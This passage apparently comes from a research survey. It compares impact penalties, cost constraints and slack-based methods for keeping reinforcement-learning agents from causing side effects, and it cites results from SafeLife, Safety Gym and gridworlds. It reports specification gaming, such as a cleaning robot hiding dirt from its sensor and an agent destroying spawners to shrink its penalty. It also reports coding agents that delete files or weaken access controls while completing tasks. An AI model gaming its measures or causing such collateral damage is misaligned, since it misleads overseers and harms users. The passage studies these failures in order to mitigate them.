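Lindner and colleagues divide the designer's problem into rewarding the task and specifying how the agent should treat the rest of its environment. Rewarding the task is easier, because the designer built the agent to do it. The specification for the rest of the environment has to cover everything that might go wrong outside the task. In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues compare this difficulty to the *frame problem*, a long-standing problem in AI. One action can have so many effects that penalising every bad one separately is impractical.

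They write that "exhaustively specifying constraints is difficult", just as specifying rewards is. In the earlier paper that introduced AUP, Turner and colleagues add that "safe RL agents can converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies" if the objective is wrong. By safe RL they mean methods that prevent irrecoverable mistakes during training. For example, a delivery robot could stay within its limit on broken vases throughout training and still learn to stack parcels in front of the fire exit.

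Ray and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their own proposal, that designers can make mistakes in cost functions as well as in rewards, so a critic could say that constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They don't deny that hand-written costs can omit harms, but they reply that designers don't have to write costs by hand, because methods that learn a reward from human judgments can also learn a cost.

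They also conjecture, without testing it, that costs are easier to reuse than rewards. A reward learned for assembling widgets may be little help in assembling doodads, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building.

If costs can be learned, the designer no longer has to foresee every harm, but somebody still has to recognise each harm when it happens. Recognising a harm is easier than foreseeing it, though it usually means that the harm has to happen at least once, even if only in a simulator.

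### What a constraint does about an unlisted harm

A cost constraint does nothing to prevent a harm that nobody listed. The solution to a constrained problem depends on the reward $r$, the named cost $c$, the limit $d$ and how the environment behaves. If a harm $h$ appears in neither $r$ nor $c$, two policies with the same return and the same cost count as equally good, even if one causes no $h$ and the other causes a hundred units of it.

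The constraint can even make things worse. Suppose the delivery robot scrapes a freshly painted wall whenever it takes the detour. Without a constraint, it takes the corridor and never touches the wall. With a limit of zero broken vases, it takes the detour and damages the wall on every trip, while its recorded cost stays at zero. A large enough fixed deduction for each broken vase would have the same effect, because the designer would still be measuring only broken vases.

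Safety Gym contains a small example of an unlisted harm. In the first constrained level of its Goal task, the robot has to avoid hazards, but it can hit the arena's one vase at no cost. In the first constrained level of the Push task, it can also hit a pillar at no cost. Researchers have used the Goal level ever since. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) defines safety in that level as staying out of hazards, and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the task as reaching the goal while avoiding hazards.

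Nobody seems to have published how often trained robots hit that vase. This would be easy to measure, because the simulator can report each kind of contact separately. A researcher could apply the limit only to hazards and check whether robots that steer around them hit the vase more or less often than unconstrained robots. An impact penalty might not protect the vase either, because the simulated vase is a small block that the robot can push, and a measure based on lost options may count moving it as a minor change.

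### Naming a harm after seeing it

Even a simple penalty can prevent most of a harm that the designer has already identified. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a board of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. Its reward depended on a sensor that counted the squares that didn't look dirty. After training on this reward, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

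Osei then defined a cost of 1 for covering dirt and 1 for ending an episode with undelivered dirt, and subtracted twice this cost from the reward. The robot also trained on demonstrations of proper cleaning. It stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four patches, but was still carrying a third patch when the test run ended.

On this board, the cost accounts exactly for the difference between what the sensor reports and what the robot achieves:

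$$\text{patches the sensor counts as cleaned} = \text{patches delivered} + \text{total cost}$$

The equation holds because every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered or covered, or the robot still has it. If a strict limit kept the total cost at 1 or below, a sensor reading of three cleaned patches would guarantee at least two deliveries. But if the robot could also switch off the sensor, it could make dirt disappear from view at no cost, and the guarantee would fail. Osei could write a complete list because the board is simple. The experiment also used only one layout.

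*RLVP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language-model agents that do system administration and customer service. The agents were supposed to follow rules such as reading a record before changing it and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke these rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for breaking them cut the violation rate to near zero, and the agents still solved most tasks with about the same number of actions.

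A list of permitted changes can catch more side effects than a list of forbidden ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses permitted changes in a benchmark of 201 tasks for agents that use software tools. Each task specifies which objects the agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone. Any other change counts as damage, so the benchmark can detect harmful edits that its designers did not anticipate.

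Such a list is practical when the task is narrow and the software records every change. It would be much harder to write for a robot in an office, where every footprint and disturbed sheet of paper is a change. It also doesn't prevent harm from permitted changes, such as entering the wrong figure in a field the agent was allowed to edit.

Detecting these effects matters because a user who sees that the task is done may not look any further. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, uses the term *harmful success* for runs in which the agent does what the user asked but also causes damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls.

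### A hidden score in SafeLife

SafeLife offers a more direct test of unanticipated harm, because the agent learns nothing about the harm during training. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds it on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Removing one cell can therefore destroy a whole pattern a few steps later. Some boards also contain *spawners*, which create new cells at random.

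The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells. The green patterns, which the reward ignores, are fragile and often in the way. At the end of an episode, a hidden score measures the difference between the green cells' arrangement and the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The score is based on how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, and an agent that disturbs nothing scores zero.

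Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to train an agent with a specific penalty for touching green cells. The agent would learn to avoid one known side effect, but the test would not show whether it could avoid side effects in general.

Turner and colleagues trained AUP on SafeLife without reference to green cells. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from different positions, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty.

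The table compares AUP with PPO with no penalty. The last column describes a much simpler method, which subtracts points for every cell that differs from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Simple state-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy board | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's | Also few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
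| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

On all four tasks, AUP reduced damage that nobody had described to it, though the reduction was modest on two. It lost reward on only one task. The simple penalty did well on the first three tasks because those boards change little on their own, so the agent caused almost every lasting difference from the starting state. On the fourth task, spawners also changed the board, and the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically.

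Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the boards used in training, usually eight per run, so an agent could have learned safe routes through those particular boards. In a separate experiment on the easiest task, they used a new board for every episode. AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO even with its worst settings. With the usual single-number compression, AUP's reward fell as the number of boards grew, but a version that used 16 numbers showed promise of reducing side effects without losing reward. They did not repeat this experiment on the other three tasks.

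The exact percentages also depend on the boards. With default settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's in that second experiment, compared with 27.8% of PPO's in the main results for the same task.

The reason AUP worked is also unclear. In the small gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects, as expected if a wider range of goals is more likely to cover the harm that matters. In SafeLife, using one goal worked well and using four or eight worked less well, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the value of so many goals that almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage.

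### A penalty that caused new damage

Wainwright and Eckersley had already tested the state-change penalty on 100 fixed boards for each task, separate from the boards used in training. The next table gives their results for removing red cells. All scores run from 0 to 1. Spawners create yellow cells at random, so even an untouched board has a yellow score of about 0.1.

| Board | Weight $w$ | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
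|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| No spawners | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Without spawners, the penalty worked as intended, although the agent completed less of the task as the penalty's weight increased. With spawners and a weight of 0.5, damage to green patterns fell slightly, but the agent destroyed most of the yellow cells. Each new yellow cell was a change from the starting state, so the agent lowered its penalty by destroying the spawners. An agent without a penalty left the yellow cells alone.

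This is the interference problem of the starting-state baseline, and AUP's stepwise baseline would not give the agent a reason to attack the spawners. The result still matters for unanticipated harm because a designer who watched only the green cells would have concluded that the penalty made the agent safer.

On a third kind of board, the agent only had to find the exit. A weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels it completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

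### When less impact is worse

A general measure of impact can also steer an agent towards a more harmful action, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant that loses $w$ points for each tonne of waste. Suppose two reactions each earn 100 points, but one releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 6 tonnes of harmless waste, so they score $100 - 2w$ and $100 - 6w$. The toxic reaction scores higher at every positive $w$, so the plant never switches to the harmless one. Once $w$ exceeds 50, both reactions score below zero and the plant shuts down.

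A limit on toxic waste would solve the problem if somebody knew which waste was toxic. If nobody knew, the constraint would favour neither reaction, while the impact penalty would reliably favour the toxic one. Impact penalties assume that a larger change is usually worse, and where that is false, a penalty can do more damage than having no protection.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous, such as when driving on a motorway. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driving agent with a stepwise baseline might decide that the least disruptive action is to stop steering.

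For example, suppose an AUP agent is driving the car toward a bend and has one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if the car steers and 1 if it does nothing and leaves the road. The penalty for steering is |10 − 1| = 9, and the scale is the goal's value after a no-op, which is 1. With $w = 0.67$, AUP subtracts about 6 points of reward for steering and nothing for leaving the road. If AUP counted only losses in the goal's value, it would stop penalizing steering but still not penalize the crash. Only the task reward would then give the agent a reason to stay on the road.

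Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction as the baseline with a policy that experts know to be safe. Such a policy takes time to design and isn't always feasible, and in 2021 they considered designing one an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. A named cost for crashes avoids this problem because it needs no baseline. A crash counts against the limit whether the car caused it by steering or by failing to steer.

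Penalties on general impact also suppress good effects. If the chemical plant could capture carbon dioxide for free, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. A constraint restricts only the effects it lists, so it allows unlisted good effects as well as unlisted harms.

Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that large effects are sometimes what people want, especially when an agent has to respond to other agents' actions. They found that none of relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method separates good high-impact actions from bad ones.

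Schimpf and Fluri also object that all three methods need a warm-up period. AUP can't calculate a useful penalty until the agent has learned the values of its auxiliary goals, which took 1.1 million steps in SafeLife. Values learned in a simulator may be wrong in the real world, and while the agent is learning them in the real world, the penalty can't yet prevent side effects. Schimpf and Fluri support their case with arguments rather than experiments, but the problem follows directly from how the methods work.

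Even after the warm-up, AUP detects a harm only if it changes the value of an auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't appear in these values. A robot's exhaust might make people in another building ill without changing what the robot can do.

### Learning which costs to add

A designer who prefers constraints can try to find the missing costs, for example by having the system ask a human overseer. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the system asks which features of the environment it may change, and chooses the questions whose answers will be most informative. The delivery robot might ask whether it may knock over vases, since the answer determines its route, but it would not need to ask about objects in rooms it never enters. The robot can ask only about features it represents, so if its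 map shows the vases as patches of floor, it cannot ask about them.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask for feedback when the impact measure is high, instead of having its reward reduced. The overseer could approve the carbon capture and forbid the toxic reaction, and the designer could add the toxic waste to the named costs. The impact measure would then only have to detect unusual effects, and a person would judge whether they were bad.

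Another way is to learn the cost from examples of harm. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, first let an agent optimise its reward with no knowledge of the side effect. They then labelled complete runs as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and trained a neural network to predict the label. The agent's new problem was

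$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat{C}_k(\tau)\big] \le d_k \;\text{ for each category of harm } k$$

where $\tau$ is a whole run, $\hat{C}_k(\tau)$ is the network's estimate of the probability that the run belongs to category $k$, and $d_k$ is the largest share of such runs that the designer will accept. A Lagrange multiplier for each category enforces the limit. Because the network judges the whole run, it can learn harms that depend on a sequence of events, which a cost for each separate step would miss.

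In one test, the agent heated a group of connected rooms. The designer had specified a range of 20 to 23.5°C, with the most reward near the middle. The designer did not know that one room contained servers and had to stay below 21°C. A run counted as mildly harmful if that room was too warm for two or three steps in a row, and severely harmful after four. Low and colleagues required 95% of runs to be harmless.

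PPO, trained only on the original reward, always failed this requirement. With the learned constraint, most of the five training runs produced a policy that met the requirement. To identify which actions had caused the harm, this method needed a model of how the building responds to heating. Without the model, it never found an acceptable policy.

The network learned from nearly 200,000 labelled runs and was about 99% accurate. Labelling that many runs at ten seconds each would take a person more than 550 hours. Two simpler grid tasks needed only about 1,700 and 3,500 labels. The servers also had to overheat in many of the runs before the agent could learn to protect them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real building. Whoever labelled the runs also knew about the servers, even though the designer of the reward didn't.

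An algorithm can learn costs from human demonstrations without first causing harm. If people always take the eight-move detour instead of the six-move corridor, they presumably see something wrong with the corridor, and the algorithm can infer a cost for entering it from the reward they give up. But the demonstrations don't show whether people are protecting the vases, avoiding a wet floor or keeping quiet near an office, so the inferred cost may not apply in another building. Low and colleagues cite earlier work that learned about side effects from several kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations.

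The state of the environment also provides evidence of what people want preserved. Turner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others based on the idea that if a room contains intact vases, people must have taken care not to break them. The method needs no labels, but it can protect only what people have already been careful to preserve.

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) partly tested Ray and colleagues' conjecture that knowledge about safety transfers between tasks. They trained a separate safety agent in SafeLife, using a side-effect signal that the simulator supplied at every step. They then trained other agents to build or remove patterns, penalizing them when their action probabilities differed greatly from the safety agent's.

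A safety agent trained on one task worked on others without further training. On 100 unseen boards where nothing changed by itself, agents guided by the safety agent matched or beat those trained with an ordinary side-effect penalty on speed and task performance. The ordinary penalty led to slightly fewer side effects when the task was to remove red cells. The transfer supports the conjecture, but the safety agent got its definition of a side effect from the simulator. Miret and colleagues also used a fixed weight to enforce the safety agent's advice, so their experiment doesn't show that a limit transfers better than a penalty.

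### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested an impact penalty and a cost constraint against harms hidden from both. Turner and colleagues discuss constrained methods in their SafeLife paper but didn't test one. Low and colleagues compared their learned constraint with PPO and an earlier method for learning side effects, but not with AUP.

SafeLife would suit such a test. The designer would name one harm, such as damage to blue patterns, and the hidden score would count damage to other patterns. The comparison needs at least four agents: one with no protection, one with a constraint on the named harm, one with an impact penalty, and one with both. Researchers would also have to run an agent with a fixed-weight penalty on the named harm, to separate the effect of what is measured from that of how it is enforced.

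Someone outside the project should choose the hidden harms after the researchers have fixed every setting, so that the researchers can't tune the impact penalty to the harms they expect. Some of the hidden harms should be reversible and some should happen far from the agent, because AUP is most likely to miss those. Some boards should also contain changes that people would welcome, so that researchers can detect an agent that prevents good effects along with bad ones. Researchers should test all the agents on new boards and compare the agents at similar levels of task reward, since an agent that stands still will usually do no damage.

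Another agent could learn a cost from a fixed number of labels for the hidden harm, perhaps a thousand. Researchers would count the harmful episodes before the agent learned to comply, which would show how much damage a designer must tolerate to discover a missing cost.

The constraint on blue patterns has no direct effect on hidden damage, so the constrained agent should do about as much of it as the unprotected one. If it does less, the two harms probably have a common cause. An agent that learns to move carefully around blue patterns may also disturb fewer green ones, and a short list of costs could then prevent some harms that the designer didn't list.

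## Can impact itself be limited instead of penalised?

A designer can limit a general impact measure just as they can limit a named cost. The agent then maximises task reward while keeping its expected impact within the limit. Several years before relative reachability and AUP, researchers worked on a simple version in which the agent may do anything as long as it can still get back to where it started.

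### Always being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, wanted robots to explore unfamiliar environments without getting stuck or breaking. One of their examples is a model helicopter that is learning to fly and can't recover by itself from a crash. They imagine that somebody recalls the robot at a random time $T$, and require that it can then return to its starting state $s_0$ with a probability of at least $\rho$:

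$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{return from } s_T \text{ to } s_0) \ge \rho$$

Here $J_r$ includes a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. If the environment's dynamics are known, the constraint is a limit on the unreachability measure with a starting-state baseline and $\gamma_r = 1$. A required probability of 0.9 limits expected unreachability at time $T$ to at most 0.1.

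A list of safe actions can't replace this condition, because safety also depends on how often the robot takes an action. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of breaking the robot. With $\rho = 0.8$, the robot can take it twice, with a 0.81 chance of surviving, but not three times. The robot must also know how to get back. Suppose it has two possible maps, each with a different route home. A route exists whichever map is right, but the robot could choose the wrong one and get stranded. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the maps the robot considers possible.

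They proved that deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It first finds the best policy for returning, then solves an ordinary constrained problem for the exploration. In simulations that included Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods. A successor, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), combined the ability to return with a named safety constraint and needed less computation.

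*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks. The agent learns one policy to do the task and another to put the environment back as it was. Before each action, the algorithm estimates how well the second policy could reset the environment after it. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent doesn't take the action, and the second policy takes over. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the threshold is the minimum probability of a successful reset.

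In a small gridworld, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 meant that a person would have had to reset the environment 78% less often, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. A simulated robot arm that pushed a puck learned the task with half as many manual resets as usual. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward. The estimates are unreliable early in training, however, so the agent can still enter a state from which it can't return.

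### The omelette objection

Krakovna and colleagues object that a strict limit of this kind is too inflexible to be a general rule about side effects. An agent that must always be able to restore its starting state can't make an omelette, however large the reward, because it can't put the eggs back together. A penalty lets the agent break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still deters it from breaking a vase for the small gain from a shortcut.

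Ray and colleagues, who favour constraints, similarly object that requiring reversibility rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, though they accept it as a good rule of thumb for some robots. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can reset the environment from at least one of the states with the highest reward. That assumption fails when the task itself is irreversible, such as making an omelette.

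Moldovan and Abbeel's limit allows some irreversible actions when $\rho$ is below 1, but this doesn't solve the omelette problem. Suppose a kitchen robot is recalled after breakfast and must be able to restore the kitchen with probability 0.9. Breaking the eggs makes that impossible, so the robot can cook on only one morning in ten. Making the reward for cooking a hundred times larger doesn't change that fraction. On the mornings when the robot does cook, it can also break every vase, because breaking the eggs already raises unreachability to its maximum.

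Relative reachability does count the additional damage. Making a three-egg omelette gives a deviation of $1 - 2^{-3} = 0.875$, and breaking a vase as well raises it to 0.9375. A limit of 0.9 on every run would therefore allow the agent to make the omelette but not to break the vase as well.

This works only because the designer knew how much impact the omelette required. If the same robot has a task that needs no eggs, a limit of 0.9 lets it break three vases. If the limit applies to the average over many runs, the robot can make an omelette every morning and break a vase on 40% of mornings, since 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.9. A limit above zero therefore resolves the objection that breaking eggs is forbidden however much reward it would earn, but it doesn't separate good irreversible actions from bad ones, and the agent uses its allowance on whatever earns the most reward.

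### Limiting the loss to the task

The designer can instead put the limit on the task. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed an agent that minimises side effects while giving up no more than a set amount of task reward, called the *slack* $\delta$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; J_N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r^{*} - J_r(\pi) \le \delta$$

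$J_N(\pi)$ is the expected total penalty for side effects, and $J_r^{*}$ is the highest return the agent could earn if it ignored them. The task comes first and side effects second, which is called *lexicographic* ordering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that, without slack, the smallest gain in the first objective outweighs any loss in the second. The delivery robot would therefore still take the corridor to gain a hundredth of a point.

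For the delivery robot, taking the corridor earns 4 points with a deviation of 3, taking the eight-move detour earns 2 with a deviation of 1, and staying in the mailroom earns 0 with a deviation of 0. If the robot has to keep to one choice, the slack determines its behaviour as follows.

| Slack $\delta$ | Lowest return allowed | Choice | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Corridor | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | Corridor | 3 |
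| 2 | 2 | Detour | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | Stay put | 0 |

Slack can also find the nine-move detour, which earns 1 point and which no penalty weight could select. With a slack of 3, staying put isn't allowed and the detour has less impact than the corridor. (If the robot could choose at random, it would do better still by taking the corridor on one trip in four and staying put otherwise, with an average deviation of 0.75.)

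Slack and cost limits are closely related. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result that a constrained problem can be rewritten as a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack. In the earlier example with routes A and B, a limit of 2 broken vases gives a best reward of 8, and a slack of 2 from the maximum reward of 10 gives a minimum of 2 broken vases. Both lead to the same mixture of routes.

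A designer who limits relative reachability has to choose an abstract number such as 0.875, whereas slack is in the units of the task. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a trip that may take at most 20% longer than the fastest one. Slack seems to suit general impact measures, which have no natural threshold. It also answers the omelette objection, because a robot with a small slack has to make the omelette on nearly every run and can reduce its impact only in other ways.

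### Setting the slack

In their fuller account, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein calculate the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid all side effects. The algorithm solves the task normally, removes every action that causes a side effect, and solves it again. The slack is the difference between the two returns. For the delivery robot this is 4 − 2 = 2. If the task is impossible without side effects, the calculated slack is infinite and the user has to choose a value.

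The method they build on enforces the slack separately at each decision. An action is allowed only if it loses at most $\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$ compared with the best action available. Even if the agent loses that much at every step, the discounted total is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. But the rule can be far too strict when a single choice loses a lot. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of 2, each decision may lose only 0.1 points. If choosing the detour loses 2 points at one junction, the agent can't take it unless the designer raises the slack to 40. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* mentions earlier work that ignored these bounds, which gives up the guarantee but may still be useful in practice.

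Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their approach on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent pushed a box to a goal and could dirty a rug on the way. In the other, a car could drive through puddles slowly, at a cost of 2 per move, or quickly, at a cost of 1, but driving quickly splashed water. The penalty was 10 for a severe side effect, such as splashing a pedestrian, and 5 for a mild one. The agent learned these penalties from feedback.

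After 500 queries about randomly chosen actions, the agent caused far fewer side effects. The researchers also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum. Side effects tended to decrease as the slack grew, while the cost of the task changed only slightly. When side effects were unavoidable, they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, because the calculated values in the other problems had usually been no higher than that. The agent still reduced the damage, provided that the feedback distinguished severe from mild side effects.

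They also compared slack with a fixed weight of 0.8, which gave the best trade-off of the weights they tried between 0.1 and 0.9. The fixed-weight agent did badly with a learned model of the side effects. With a perfect model it did much better, and was sometimes comparable to an agent that knew every side effect in advance. They adapted this baseline from relative reachability but measured deviation with the learned model, so the experiment doesn't test a general impact measure as either a penalty or a limit. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) later extended the slack method to groups of agents whose actions jointly cause side effects.

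Slack does not limit how much harm the agent can do. If every route within the slack leads past the vases, the robot breaks them, and it would harm a person in the same way. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They also acknowledge that the agent will use all of its slack for a very small improvement. In their example, it gives up another quarter of the task's value to reduce the side-effect penalty by three units.

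### No more harm than a default policy

A limit can also apply only to the harm an agent adds. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, consider vehicles that may start in a situation where a collision is already unavoidable. An ordinary constraint can't be met there, which makes Lagrangian training unstable. They instead compare the agent with a default policy $\mu$, such as braking as hard as possible. In simplified form, the *counterfactual harm* at state $s_t$ is

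$$H(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; v_\pi - \max(0,\, v_\mu)\big)\Big]$$

where $v_\pi$ is the worst violation of the safety rule that follows under the agent's policy, and $v_\mu$ is the worst that would have followed if the default policy had taken over at $s_t$. A value of zero or below means that the vehicle stays safe. The constraint requires expected harm to be zero.

If braking would have led to a collision of severity 3 and the agent's policy leads to one of severity 5, the harm is 2. If both lead to severity 3, the harm is zero. The comparison uses the same chance events for both policies. Suppose, for example, that the road is equally likely to be icy or dry. The default policy has a collision of severity 4 on ice and none on a dry road, while the agent has none on ice and a collision of severity 4 on a dry road. Both policies have an average severity of 2, but the agent causes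 an avoidable collision whenever the road is dry, so its expected harm is 2.

Vaskov and colleagues trained a rover to drive round a U-shaped track and a lorry to park its trailer. They tested each policy from 20,000 random starting states, including many where the default policy couldn't avoid a violation. The table shows the probability that the agent causes harm ("harm") and the probability that it reaches its goal safely from a state where the default policy would have stayed safe ("success").

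| What the constraint limits | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Lorry: harm | Lorry: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unsafe steps | 6% | 95% | 18% | 90% |
| Average violation, to the default policy's average over all starts | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| Average violation, to the default policy's average from each state | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Severity of counterfactual harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
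| Probability of counterfactual harm | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

A different version of the harm constraint did best in each environment. The extra simulation made training 5% slower for the rover and 25% slower for the lorry. None of the policies achieved the required harm of zero.

This method uses the baseline from impact penalties and the named cost from constrained learning. Its default policy is braking rather than a no-op, so it avoids the problem of the car that does nothing on a motorway. But it compares only violations of the designer's rule, so destroying a flower bed counts as harm only if the rule covers flower beds. In principle, the designer could replace the violation with a general measure of deviation, but would still have to supply a safe default policy and a simulator that can replay the same chance events.

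### Thresholds on a general measure

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, come closer to limiting impact in general. Their agent estimates task reward and impact separately, and they tested several ways of using the two estimates to choose actions. In one, the agent takes the most rewarding action whose predicted impact is within a threshold, or the action with the least predicted impact if none is. If the threshold is 2, the agent prefers an action with a task value of 8 and an impact of 1.9 to one with a task value of 20 and an impact of 3.

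Their impact signal is the change in a *potential*, a number calculated from the state of the environment. Without discounting, the changes over an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. If opening a door lowers the potential by 1, closing it raises the potential by 1, so the total is zero. The measure doesn't depend on the task, and nobody has to write a separate reward for each harm.

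Thresholds make the agent sensitive to small errors in its impact estimates. With a limit of 2, an agent that estimates an action's impact as 2.1 when it is really 1.9 rejects that action and may switch to a much less useful one. Vamplew and colleagues identified this problem, and Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) found that noisy estimates also have a critical effect on stability and convergence in environments with chance events. With a fixed-weight penalty, a small error changes an action's score only slightly, so an error of 0.2 changes the agent's choice only if two actions have nearly equal scores.

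Overman and Bayati tune the weight on an AUP-like penalty to meet a target rate of bad outcomes, so they limit that rate rather than impact itself.

### What a total impact limit would reward

No published study appears to have examined how an agent uses a total allowance of general impact, so the incentives described here are inferences from the formulas, except where a paper is named.

A limit guarantees a maximum, but impact below it is not penalised, so the agent has no reason to reduce its impact further. With an average limit of 3, the delivery robot takes the corridor on every trip. With a limit of 2, it takes the corridor on half of its trips and the detour on the rest. A penalty with $w = 1.5$ makes it take the detour every time.

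The robot may also use its allowance on one large harm. Since relative reachability is 0.5 for one broken vase and almost 1 for a hundred, an average limit of 0.5 allows the robot to break one vase on every trip or a hundred on every second trip. If the route past the hundred vases earns enough extra reward, the robot will choose the second option and break fifty times as many vases. A penalty based on the same measure has a similar fault.

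If the measure grows in proportion to damage, breaking a hundred vases uses a hundred times as much of the allowance as breaking one. But one accident of size 5 still counts the same as five accidents of size 1. A separate limit on each step would rule out the single large accident, though the designer would then have to set two numbers.

Neither limit helps if the measure ranks harms wrongly. In the chemical plant example, one reaction releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 6 tonnes of harmless waste. A limit of 5 tonnes on every run allows only the toxic one. A limit above 6 tonnes allows both, and they earn the same reward, so the agent could choose either.

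Whether the agent can regain its allowance by undoing its effects depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues showed that an inaction baseline gives a penalised agent a reason to offset its rescue of the vase by putting it back on the conveyor belt. Under a limit, the incentive to offset depends on how tight the limit is. Suppose the intact vase adds 1 to the total deviation at each of the 18 remaining steps. With a limit of 20, the agent can leave the vase where it is safe and has no incentive to put it back. With a limit of 5, leaving it there on every run would exceed the allowance, so the agent has to put it back on most runs.

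Some undoing is desirable, such as closing the open front door in Lindner and colleagues' example. With a potential-based total, the agent regains its allowance when it closes the door, but also when it reverses the result of its task. With the stepwise baseline, it doesn't regain the allowance in either case. If the measure also counts closing the door as a change, as AUP may, an agent near its limit has a reason to leave the door open.

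Other people's actions can also use up the impact allowance. In the sushi restaurant, an agent that must always be able to restore the starting state would have to stop the person from eating. If the agent couldn't stop them, no policy would meet the limit. Using an inaction baseline avoids this problem.
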